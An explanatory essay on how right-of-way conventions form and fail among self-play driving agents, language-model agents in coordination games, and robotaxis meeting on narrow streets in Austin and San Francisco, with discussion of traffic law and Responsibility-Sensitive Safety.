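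Signals can acquire different meanings in the same way. Pal and colleagues' cars saw each traffic light as one of three unlabelled numbers. The researchers had to work out which number meant red, yellow or green by watching how each trained network responded.

The more cues agents can perceive, the more ways they can disagree. Suppose two cars can see which of them arrived first, which is northbound and which is larger. The first to arrive may be northbound or southbound, and larger or smaller, so there are four possible situations. A rule can send either the first or the second car through in each, so 16 rules always let exactly one car go. Two training runs that picked among them at random would agree completely only one time in 16. Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same problem on a far larger scale when agents had to invent a language. With 20 symbols available to name three landmarks,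 there were at least 6,840 incompatible codes, and agents from separate runs could not communicate.

Mistakes are easier to correct in real driving than in the contest, because a car can revise its move. Sisask and colleagues' cars chose an action ten times a second, so a car that had started to press on could still brake. Opposite conventions may therefore cause hesitation more often than crashes.

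Tests with unfamiliar drivers show some sign of this. Sisask and colleagues placed their network among cars that followed hand-written rules. In some tests, their car tried to pass a vehicle in its lane while another came towards it. Their car and the oncoming one braked in time, but then neither moved again. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their network in the same simulator, gridlocks caused by the simulator's own cars accounted for a third of the recorded infractions. Neither network had learned to resolve a standoff with a driver that didn't respond as its own copies did.

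Human drivers are also unfamiliar partners for cars trained by self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. These cars collided in 1.0% of tests among copies of themselves and in 2.7% of tests among recorded human drivers. Some of the difference arose because the recorded drivers couldn't swerve or brake in response to the cars, but the cars were at fault in 2.1% of the tests with recorded drivers.

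### Learning an existing convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed a remedy for an agent that is about to join an established population. The agent still trains with copies of itself in a simulator, but it also receives a few observations of what members of that population did in particular situations. Training then maximizes

reward in the simulator + λ × Σ log(probability the agent gives to each observed move),

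where λ sets how much the observations count. If a member of the population kept right and the agent would do so in the same situation only 1% of the time, that observation contributes −4.6. If the agent would do so 90% of the time, it contributes −0.1. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the observed moves, while the simulator teaches it everything else about driving.

In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to lead agents to the correct convention. That is far too few for an agent to learn to drive by imitation alone. They were enough here because self-play had already narrowed the possibilities to keeping left or keeping right, so the observations only had to determine which one the agents learned. This is the same idea as a tipping point, except that the designer chooses where training starts relative to it.

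Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a version of this for a simple kind of learning in which two agents take turns choosing their best reply to each other. Starting with the observed moves never makes the agents miss a convention they would otherwise have reached, and it leads them to that convention from some starting points that would have led elsewhere. The proof covers games where learning always settles and where an agent gains more from following a convention the more closely the other agent follows it. Owner-first has the second property because an owner gains more by pressing on when newcomers reliably yield.

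The method can teach a convention that agents would almost never reach through self-play alone. In a hunting game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each. An agent that went after the stag alone got nothing. Pairs trained only by self-play never learned to hunt together, but agents given a moderate number of observations of a partner that hunted often did. A newly trained car might similarly learn to fit in with newcomer-first traffic, even if self-play alone would nearly always have led it to owner-first.

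Cornelisse and colleagues applied a similar idea to realistic driving. They trained one network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving (200 nine-second clips), then trained a second by self-play, with a penalty when its choices differed too much from the first network's. At-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of tests with recorded human drivers. In the videos, the cars yielded at junctions more often and stopped cutting in.

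It is unclear how much of this improvement came from learning human priority rules, because the cars also became much slower. They took an average of 64 steps to finish a test, up from 38, and a slower car has more time to avoid a crash whatever rule it follows. In the 200 tests with the most crossing paths, where right of way matters most, the improved cars were still at fault in 2 to 3% of cases.

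A few observations can also leave the rule ambiguous, as precedents do. If every car that arrived first in the sample was northbound, self-play won't determine whether priority depends on arrival or direction, because either rule works perfectly among agents that share it. Agents can tell the two rules apart only if the sample includes a southbound car that arrived first.

The remedy also assumes a settled population to observe. If one company's cars follow owner-first, another's follow newcomer-first, and each company retrains its cars on observations of the other's, the two fleets swap conventions and remain mismatched. One company has to keep its rule while the other changes. Lerer and Peysakhovich studied only agents that had no reason to deviate from cooperation, and they left cases with conflicting interests to later work. Right of way is such a case, since a company might prefer to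 wait for the other to adapt.

### Avoiding arbitrary choices

In 2020, Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alexander Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster proposed a different method, other-play, for agents that will meet strangers and cannot observe anyone beforehand. It trains an agent to avoid choices that a stranger could not predict.

Suppose two robots have to meet at one of three doors without communicating. Two of the doors are identical and worth 1 to each robot, and the third is slightly further away and worth 0.9. In ordinary self-play, the robots soon settle on one of the identical doors and score 1 every time. But robots from another training run may have settled on the other, so robots paired across runs, in cross-play, score 0.5 on average. Other-play swaps the labels of the identical doors at random for one of the two robots during training. A robot that favours either of them then averages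 0.5, so the robots learn to use the third door. Robots from separate runs all make this choice and score 0.9.

This works because one option stands out. On the narrow street, exactly one car has to go, but if the cars are identical and there is no cue, there is no reason to choose one over the other.

Hu and colleagues designed other-play for agents that share a reward, so suppose the two cars split their total payoff equally. In ordinary self-play, they could learn "car A goes and car B waits" and average 2. Other-play swaps the labels A and B for one of the cars half the time. When the labels are swapped, both cars go or both wait, which lowers the overall average to 0.5. The best average under other-play is 1.17, which identical cars get by each going at random one time in six. Even this behavior wouldn't last if each car kept its own payoff.

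Arrival order doesn't automatically solve the problem. If it has no effect on the payoffs, and so is a pure convention, the owner-first and newcomer-first rules are symmetric. Other-play would then treat "first" and "second" as interchangeable labels, like the identical doors, so it couldn't use arrival order, and the best average would again be 1.17.

A slight advantage for one rule is enough to change this. Suppose an owner that gives way to a newcomer loses an extra 0.2 because it has to reverse. The average payoff is then 1.9 if everyone follows newcomer-first, but still 2 if everyone follows owner-first. Because the rules are no longer interchangeable, agents in separate training runs can all learn owner-first without having met. Two companies that can't observe each other's cars may therefore benefit more from including such small differences in their training simulators than from removing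 them to keep the contest fair.

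## Conventions among language-model agents

A driving program trained by self-play has only the right-of-way rules it developed in simulation. A language model is trained to predict human text, including traffic codes, property law and many arguments about queues, before it interacts with another agent. Two models from rival companies might therefore agree on who has priority in their first encounter, as Sugden and a stranger did at the narrow bridge.

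They would be relying on a focal point, Schelling's term for an option that stands out enough that people who can't communicate each expect the other to choose it. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would win one time in 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

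The argument that language models could do the same with right of way has four premises.

1. Models from different companies have read much the same human rules.
2. The same rule therefore stands out to each of them.
3. Each model acts on that rule and expects the other to do so.
4. It does so even when the rule favours the other side.

If all four premises hold, models can share a convention without being trained together or observing each other. No one seriously disputes that their training data overlaps. The other three premises are harder to establish, and most of the experiments test only one or two of them.

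### What stands out to models and to people

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had several possible answers. Some participants simply picked one, some guessed what a random partner would pick, and some tried to match their partner. The score starts from the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer,

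Σ m(m − 1) / n(n − 1),

where n is the number of players and m is the number who chose a given answer. If seven out of ten players choose one answer and three choose another, the chance is 48/90, or 53%. The researchers multiplied this by the number of possible answers, so random choice scores about 1 however many answers there are.

When the task was simply to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their lead shrank when the task was to match a partner. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones, where the models favoured options in the middle. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote a long justification and then took the first option in a shuffled list, so a partner that saw the list in another order would have chosen something else.

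Prompting the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above, whereas asking for the most salient option had little effect. The models had apparently learned a good deal about what people find prominent but didn't use it by default. The score measures agreement only within a group, so models and people could score equally well while favouring different answers.

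Another of their tests, the Bargaining Table game, is closer to a contest. Two players sit at different places on a board and separately decide who should get each disk. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. For a disk worth 10, a player that expects the other to claim it should give it up, since that earns 0 instead of −2. Players can use distance as a cue and assign each disk to the nearer player.

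Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of university students in a game where two players claim disks on a board without talking. The model did about as well as a fixed strategy that gives every disk to the nearer player. With the standard prompt, the students averaged a payoff of 32 against this model and 19 against a smaller version, while both models earned about 28.5. The larger model probably claimed fewer of the disks that the students also claimed. This is the best evidence here that a language model and a person can divide contested items without talking, but it comes from one family of models and a board where distance was easy to see.

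### A tunnel with room for one

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game much like the narrow street. Two agents start at opposite ends of a five-tile tunnel and have to swap places. The middle tile holds only one of them, and if both try to enter it at once, neither moves. The pair loses 1 point every turn until both have crossed. Because they share this loss, neither does worse by going second.

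The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Text agents chose each move during the game and played copies of themselves. Code agents each wrote a complete program beforehand, which was paired with programs written by other models. The researchers warned the agents that their partners would be independent and asked for choices that would work well with those partners.

Text agents almost always got through the tunnel. If failure is defined as losing at least 20 points, Grok 4.1 Fast never failed and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games. GPT-5.2 still lost 8.9 points on average, compared with 5 for the best programs, so it wasted about four turns per crossing.

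When paired, programs from different models failed 17% of the time. One program by Claude Opus 4.5 and one by GPT-5.2 both used the direction of travel to decide which agent went first. Claude's program gave priority to the agent travelling left, which it described as a natural convention, while GPT-5.2's gave priority to the agent travelling right. Overall, GPT-5.2's programs failed in 8% of games with other models' programs, and Claude's failed in 31%.

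Programs written by the same model weren't always compatible either. The researchers paired six programs that Claude had written on separate occasions. Each worked perfectly when it played both roles, but two of the three pairs failed. The failure rate is very uncertain with only three pairs, but a single model can evidently write incompatible right-of-way rules from the same description.

The tunnel was one of nine tasks. This table gives the failure rates for five of them.

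| Task | Grok 4.1 Fast with a copy (text) | GPT-5.2 with a copy (text) | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap places through a narrow tunnel | 0% | 2% | 17% |
| Cross a bridge that can't hold both for long | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Signal which animal is behind a wall | 53% | 9% | 51% |
| Agree on the meaning of signals over ten rounds | 4% | 16% | 39% |
| Signal a card, with a safe alternative | 21% | 20% | 3% |

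### Expecting a convention that isn't there

In the task with the animal, one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can switch on a light, leave it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The light could mean "cat" or "dog" equally well, so players who have never met should remove the wall, which guarantees a net gain of 5 points.

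Programs from different models averaged −0.5. In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that neither meaning was inherently preferable, but that an action, such as switching the light on, usually stands for the first option (the cat) and inaction for the second (the dog). GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as a warning, which it also treated as the usual meaning, and guessed "dog".

Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This made results worse, though it should have helped if a model had a stable sense of which meaning is natural, because the copy would share it. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It switched the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light conveyed nothing. The models became more confident that they shared a convention, but no more consistent about what it was.

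Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting but removed it 74% of the time at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time at any setting, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

The researchers found the same problem in a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about shared conventions. In one game, Gemini gave a hint that pointed to two cards, only one of which was worth playing. GPT-5.2 assumed a sensible partner would never point to a useless card and played the wrong one, which lost the game.

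### Too many focal points

The models often defaulted to alphabetical order, sometimes with very good results. In the card task, a first player holding card 1 or 2 could signal it with the letters A and C, or choose B for a safe 8 points. Models independently used A for 1 and C for 2. Programs from different models averaged 9.5 points out of 10 and failed in only 3% of games. Agents with no knowledge of letters and numbers would have had to take the safe option, so knowledge learned from similar text can give agents a shared convention even if they have never interacted.

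Alphabetical order is less dependable when agents could use another order instead. The ten-round task listed the signals as square and circle, and the levers as blue and red. Grok paired them in the order listed, so the square meant blue, while Gemini sorted both lists alphabetically, so the circle meant blue. Translation can also reverse alphabetical order, since the German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

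In another game, agents had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably took the higher payoff. Either the arrow or the higher payoff would have been a good focal point on its own.

The number of right-of-way rules people have written down is a serious problem for the premise that the same rule stands out to every model. These rules include first come first served, give way to the right, and let the larger vehicle through. A model trained on all of them must still predict which one its partner will apply. Training on more text adds candidate rules as well as shared knowledge.

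Hayler and colleagues proposed that developers give their agents a common set of principles. Their version told agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, including any assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. Text agents from different companies removed the wall in every game when given these principles. But right of way is such an assignment, so the principles rule out the convention that two agents need on a narrow street.

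In the bridge task, two agents have to cross in as few turns as possible, but if both are on the bridge for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points. Without the principle, Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14% of games and averaged −150, which implies that nearly all the failures were collapses. With it, the average improved to −16 but the failure rate rose to 30%, because the agents stood waiting for each other to start instead of collapsing the bridge.

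### Why caution doesn't settle who goes first

Language models can seem better at handling contests than they are because many tests reward both sides for backing down. In *Chicken*, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. The worst result is a crash, like a fight between two hawks in the hawk-dove game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 379 high-stakes scenarios with this structure and had each of 15 models play against itself. They report that both sides cooperated in 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92%, and Qwen3 8B, a small open model, scored 36%.

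The figure is the share of cases with the highest total payoff. In some scenarios, the total is just as high when only one side swerves, so those cases count too. In most of the counted cases, though, both sides appear to have yielded.

When two cars both yield on the narrow street, they reach a standoff. Cars that always yielded would average only half of what they would get under a convention. They would also be easy to exploit, because a single car that pressed on would go first every time.

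A much larger set of tests also suggests that many models are very cautious. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In a group of four games that included two versions of Chicken, 20 of the models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. If cars on the street pressed on 9% of the time, 83% of meetings would end in a standoff and under 1% in a clash. The index also covers two signalling games, so it is only a rough guide to how the models would behave on a road.

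Another game in Cobben and colleagues' benchmark is more like right of way. In *Battle of the Sexes*, two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, so they can match only if one accepts the option it likes less. Without communication, the models matched in 47% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

Playing against a copy helps explain this. If a model and its copy each choose their own favourite with probability q, they match with probability 2q(1 − q), which can't exceed 50%. If both always insist on their favourite or both always defer, they never match. GPT-5 Nano matched in only 23% of cases, about what it would get by insisting or deferring 87% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68%. One fixed rate of insistence can't produce that, so something in the scenarios, such as the story or the order of the options, must have distinguished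 the two copies or led them to the same option.

Cobben and colleagues tried several ways of improving the results with six of the models. In Chicken, adding an exchange of messages to the prompt raised crashes from 6% to 26%, and adding a binding contract raised them to 38%. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. This was the best reply to what each had been told, but two agents that both expect the other to yield will crash. A trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each side worked best, raising the share of best outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. The mediator plays the same role as a traffic light in correlated equilibrium, so this approach requires someone to operate it.

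Models also differ greatly in how often they make sacrifices for a joint gain. In Affonso's cooperation games, which include the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or generation. Rates also changed between versions, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

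A lack of generosity matters less for right of way than for the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting whatever the other player does, but a selfish newcomer on the street does better by yielding if it expects the owner to press on. A model with no generosity could therefore follow owner-first. The change between versions is more worrying, because a partner that has learned what to expect from one version could be wrong about the next.

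### Taking turns and sharing limited capacity

Two models that meet repeatedly could take turns instead. However, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports that in an early test by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 behaved selfishly in repeated games and couldn't match simple turn-taking conventions.

Newer models show little sign of having solved this, since those in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* rarely kept alternating. Affonso's 25 models had similar overall coordination scores, from 0.62 to 0.85, but these scores combine *Battle of the Sexes* with games in which both sides want the same outcome, so they don't show how often a model gave up its turn.

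Repeated meetings help agents coordinate when nobody has to give anything up. In Hayler and colleagues' ten-round signalling task, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 out of 100 points, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. The agents could see what happened after each signal and settle on its meaning. Models therefore seem able to build a convention from shared experience, but they may find it harder to accept a smaller payoff now in return for a larger one next time.

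Mori and Johnson tested several agents at once. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a resource with fixed capacity. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds. When four agents shared a resource with capacity for two, groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents that decided by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

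The researchers suggest that models that reason alike from the same history make the same move at the same time. This is plausible because nothing in the game gave the agents different roles. But the larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, including the personalities their prompts gave them. With three agents and room for only one, cautious agents caused an overload in 25% of rounds, compared with 89% for optimistic agents.

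The payoffs were also partly responsible. An agent scored 1 for requesting when there was room or for staying out when the system was overloaded, and −1 otherwise. If two of the four agents make requests and fill the system, a third scores −1 whether it joins them or stays out. Clashing is then no worse for it than yielding, which violates the first condition for a convention without a controller.

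Coin flips are therefore a good benchmark for safety but a poor one for predicting self-interested agents' behaviour, because an agent facing three coin-flippers earns 0 on average by requesting and −0.75 by staying out. If all four agents randomise so that neither move earns more on average, each makes a request about 65% of the time and the system is overloaded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that figure. The larger ones were well above it, and synchronised reasoning or the prompts may explain the difference.

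### Naming games and committed minorities

Groups of models can also develop conventions that none of them started with. In a naming game, such as Centola and Baronchelli's experiment with pictures of faces, paired agents gain if they propose the same name. Affonso cites recent simulations in which populations of language models developed social conventions much as people do.

A committed minority can also overturn a settled name. In August 2026, six agents in a group of 24 stuck to a rival convention and brought the whole group over to it within 162 interactions, an average of 13 or 14 per agent if each interaction involved two agents. This was one run of one model, so it doesn't show how often a minority of this size would succeed.

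A quarter is well below the tipping point of one half on the narrow street. If 25% of cars were committed to newcomer-first, a car that knew this would average 1.25 by staying with owner-first and −0.25 by switching. But agents that judge from a few recent meetings can be misled. Suppose each of the other cars looks at seven past moves, as in the earlier example of Young's model. At first, about 7% of samples will contain at least four moves by committed cars, and the cars that see those samples will switch. That raises the share of newcomer-first moves from 25% to about 30%, so about 13% of the next samples will be misleading. The share keeps growing until the whole population has switched. Short memories could therefore make a right-of-way convention vulnerable to a committed minority too.

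Otherwise, naming games are weak evidence about contests, because nobody loses by agreeing. An agent that switches to the name its partner uses gets the full reward, so it has no reason to care which name is adopted. On the street, a car that is the owner in nine meetings out of ten gets an average payoff of 3.6 under owner-first and 0.4 under newcomer-first, so its developer would have a strong reason to resist a change to newcomer-first. Agents in a contest can also gain by holding out while a convention forms, like the radio that never backs off from a shared channel, whereas an agent that holds out in a naming game only misses rewards until the others switch to its name.

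### Markers for ownership

Agents sharing a space in 2026 devised their own markers, including "owner", "hold" and "stop". An owner marker can substitute for arrival order when nobody saw who came first, because it visibly distinguishes the agent that has claimed something from one that comes later. These words already have those meanings in human writing, which may have made them easy for other models to understand.

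It is unknown how well the agents complied with the ownership markers. An agent that leaves a marked item alone may be respecting the marker, or it may have no use for the item. Measuring compliance requires counting how often agents held back when they wanted an item another agent had marked, could have taken it, and would have gained by doing so if the owner had given way. Without that count, the markers are evidence that language models can invent signs of ownership, but not that those signs determine who yields.

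## Right of way between driverless cars

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed three driverless taxis, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Amazon's Zoox, stuck on one narrow street. Herger (2026) shared the video in *First Robotaxi Triell* and called it the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier "duels" between two cars. Herger argued that robotaxis first learned to cope with erratic human drivers and now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way.

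### The encounters in Austin

A Waymo and a Zoox met head on in a street with parked cars on both sides, and a Cybercab got stuck with them, according to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward and that the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but that several attempts failed to clear the street.

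Both accounts depend on the video and the description that came with it. Neither records which car reached the narrow part first, how long the cars were stuck or how they got out, and neither includes a statement from any of the companies.

The three services had shared the city for less than two months. 凤凰网 reported that Waymo had offered paid rides in Austin since March 2025 and had about 250 cars there, and that Zoox arrived in March 2026. Tesla opened the Cybercab to the public on 4 September, a day after the launch event covered in *Tesla launches Cybercab in Austin* (Aldis, 2026). Two companies' cars meet roughly in proportion to the product of their fleet sizes, so if both fleets double, they will meet about four times as often.

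In the terms of the contest, the Waymo pressed on and the Cybercab tried to yield, which would have settled the matter if they had been the only two cars. It is less clear what the Zoox did. If it also pressed on, it and the Waymo clashed, although their brakes kept them from colliding. If it was waiting for a gap that never opened, there may have been no conflict over who should go, and the street had no room for the move.

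Braking in time changes the penalty for a clash but doesn't remove it. Two cars that press on in the contest average −3 each, largely because of the damage. Robotaxis that stop nose to nose both lose only time. If being stuck until someone from the company steps in is also scored as −3 for each car, the payoffs don't change, and yielding is still the best reply to a car that presses on. The first premise of the argument for conventions would fail only if the software treated a long blockage as no worse than giving way.

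Arrival order was the obvious cue, but a third car makes it harder to use. Suppose the Zoox arrived first, the Waymo then entered from the other end, and the Cybercab pulled up behind the Waymo. Under owner-first, the Waymo should back out, but it can't until the Cybercab does, so the Cybercab has to make way for a car it isn't facing. The actual positions may have been different, but any queue on a narrow street can create this problem.

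*CoSafe* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for groups of automated vehicles, defines a deadlock as a circular chain of waiting. Each vehicle waits because the next one's position or planned path blocks it, and none can move forward until at least one changes its plan. Detecting such a chain requires a view of the whole scene, which a single car on a street lined with parked cars may not have. Research on the problem is recent. *STCLocker* (2025), which searches for traffic scenarios that produce these deadlocks, describes itself as the first study of how well driving systems cooperate.

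The next encounter was between cars from two companies. On 3 November, Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Tesla Cybercab, posted a photograph of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with his car. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reported his explanation that the Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane while a second Waymo came up behind him. A second photograph, taken from the street, shows the Cybercab boxed in. The account comes from Dowling alone, and Alvarez quoted nobody from Waymo or Tesla.

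This time the direction of the lane was a clear cue. The Cybercab was where it should have been, so it had priority. But both cars had stopped, and waiting alone would not end the standoff. The Cybercab couldn't reverse because of the second Waymo, and the first Waymo would have had to back towards the junction. Once two cars are face to face, a convention has to settle which one backs out as well as which one goes first.

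Cars from a single company get stuck too. A video posted on 6 December 2025 shows three Waymos on a San Francisco street. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports that one car facing uphill had lightly collided with another that was apparently leaving a driveway, and that the two blocked a third. InsideEVs' *'Causing "Waymo" Problems Than Necessary!'* adds that the street was steep and narrow. The collision may have been what stopped the first two cars, so this is weak evidence of a failure to agree on priority.

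*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) cites reports of cars from one company blocking each other at narrow junctions and in parking lots. It attributes such deadlocks either to the symmetry problem of identical programs or to agents preferring different solutions, for example when they disagree about which car should pull over. A car can't determine in advance which kind of opponent it faces, so its designers have to prepare it for both.

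### What traffic law settles

Traffic law supplies a cue for the most common meetings, so drivers seldom have to work out priority for themselves.

| Meeting | Who goes first | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with working traffic lights | The car with the green light | The light |
| Four-way stop, cars arrive separately | The first to arrive | Arrival order |
| Four-way stop, two cars arrive together on crossing roads | The car on the right | Position |
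| Four-way stop, four cars arrive together | Not settled | None |
| Narrow road on a hill (California) | The car going uphill | Slope |
| Narrow flat street, cars parked on both sides | Not settled | None |

Under section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, when two vehicles enter a junction from different roads at the same time, "the driver of the vehicle on the left shall yield the right-of-way". The rule also works for three cars, because one of them has nobody on its right and can go first. With four, each car waits for the one on its right, so none can go. People usually break the deadlock by waving another driver through.

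Two driving programs can also follow this law and still assign right of way differently, because the section doesn't define "the same time" in seconds. Suppose one car arrives 0.3 seconds before another on its right. The first car's software treats arrivals less than 0.2 seconds apart as a tie, so the first car goes because it arrived first. The second car's software uses a limit of 0.5 seconds, so it registers a tie and the second car also goes, because it is on the right. If the two limits were swapped, both cars would wait. The fourth premise, that both sides read the cue in the same way, can therefore fail because two companies chose different limits, which neither has any reason to publish.

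Priority from the right doesn't help two cars that meet head on, since neither is on the other's right. Christoph Killing, who studied such meetings at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tech Briefs that traffic rules coordinate cars at a four-way stop but not two cars meeting on a street lined with parked cars. They have equal right of way and have to negotiate. German law requires a driver with an obstacle on their own side to let oncoming traffic through, but this doesn't determine who goes first when both sides are full of parked cars.

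California has a more complete rule for hills, with no equivalent for flat roads. Under section 21661, when two vehicles meet on a slope too narrow for both, the one going down must yield and, if necessary, back up to a place where they can pass. The rule doesn't depend on timing, and both drivers can see the slope.

Austin can't set its own rules for driverless cars because in 2017 Texas barred its cities from regulating them (Texas Tribune, 2026). New state regulations were not due to take effect until May 2026.

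### When the lights fail

When a traffic light loses power, drivers lose their shared signal. In California, they must then stop and proceed when it is safe, and if two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. In effect, a convention based on arrival order replaces the one based on the light.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested whether driverless cars could make that change in large numbers. Waymos stopped at dark junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said in a blog post a few days later that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm its choice, and so many arrived at once that some cars waited in the road for a reply.

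A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive each minute, then after half an hour 600 are waiting and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. The cars' software already contained the right convention, but delays arose because it sometimes needed approval from a central office to apply it. Waymo planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

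Either a traffic light or a police officer's directions would normally determine who goes, but the two can conflict when an officer directs traffic at a working light. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the Austin Chronicle that driverless cars were complying more with traffic signals than with officers' directions. If an officer waves northbound traffic through a red light, a human driver will go, but an eastbound robotaxi with a green light may go too.

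In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update, partly because of how they handled junctions that people were directing by hand. Hogan argued in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is social as well as governed by rules. When traffic lights fail, people improvise an order by nodding and waving. He expected robotaxis to learn these situations one recall at a time. That is plausible for hand signals, which the company can study. It is less promising for encounters between robotaxis, because one company's update can change the behaviour that another company has just adapted to.

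### "Given, not taken"

The best-known attempt to write such duties into driving software is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes how RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematical limits on how a car may accelerate and brake. RSS starts from five rules, and the third is "Right-of-way is given, not taken". The fifth requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, so a car with priority must brake for one that has wrongly taken its turn.

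RSS defines a safe distance for each kind of meeting. For two cars driving towards each other, it is

distance covered by both while reacting + v₁² / 2b₁ + v₂² / 2b₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the highest speeds they could reach before they start braking, and b₁ and b₂ are how hard each must then brake. If one car is on the wrong side of the road, it has to brake harder than the other.

Suppose both cars approach each other at 5 metres per second, about 18 km/h. Each takes half a second to react and could speed up by 1 metre per second in that time, so it could travel 2.75 m before braking. If the car in the correct lane then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another 9 m to stop. The wrong-way car must brake at 4 m/s² and needs another 4.5 m. The safe distance is therefore about 19 m, and once the gap is smaller than that, both cars must brake to a halt.

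This would keep the cars from hitting each other, but it wouldn't get them past each other. The safe distance shrinks quickly near walking pace and below, to only about 0.9 m for cars that have almost stopped. Two cars could stop, creep forward until they were a metre apart and stop again. RSS would then allow each car to back away but not require it, so both could stay there indefinitely without breaking a rule. No public evidence shows that the cars in Austin used RSS, but a car that edges forward without touching anything, as the Waymo reportedly did, would be acting consistently with it.

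Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions occur on a multi-lane road if every car responds as the rules require. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the proof for one car assumes the others also act responsibly. Shalev-Shwartz's group also proposed that regulators set the reaction times and braking rates, because these numbers determine what each driver may assume about the others. This is a good reason to set common numbers elsewhere too, including the time limit for a tie at a four-way stop.

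Under RSS, a car works out its proper response to each other car separately and then follows the strictest one. This makes RSS practical because it saves a great deal of computing, but checking cars in pairs can't reveal a deadlock in which three cars each wait for the next. *CoSafe* therefore treats deadlock as a separate hazard alongside collisions and checks for it across the whole group.

The designers of RSS wanted cars to drive with some agility, since a car that never affected anyone else's movement would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists a sixth rule from RSS, under which a car changing lanes shouldn't wait forever for a perfect gap. That rule permits some assertiveness, but it doesn't determine which of two equally placed cars should be assertive.

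*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) similarly criticizes RSS for not defining right of way or specifying when it passes from one car to another. It proposes a first-come, first-served approach in which each patch of road has one owner at a time. Where no other rule applies, the owner is usually the car that can occupy the patch faster and more easily.

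Giving priority to the car that will reach the narrow part first is close to the owner-first convention, except that a car can gain priority by speeding up. A car 20 m away travelling at 4 m/s will arrive in 5 seconds, and a car 30 m away travelling at 10 m/s will arrive in 3. The faster car has priority even though it is further away, unless the slower one speeds up enough to arrive first, so the rule encourages cars to race. Giving priority to the first car to reach a fixed line is harder to dispute, but it also rewards the faster car.

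The RSS rule that right of way is "given, not taken" also makes the convention less stable. In the contest, a newcomer yields because the owner will press on. Under RSS, an owner that can still stop must stop if the newcomer goes anyway, so the newcomer gets 4 instead of −3. The fifth premise, that nobody gains by deviating, then fails unless something outside the meeting, such as a fine, offsets the gain. People can exploit the same caution, but few would want to remove it, because cars would then enforce their priority by crashing.

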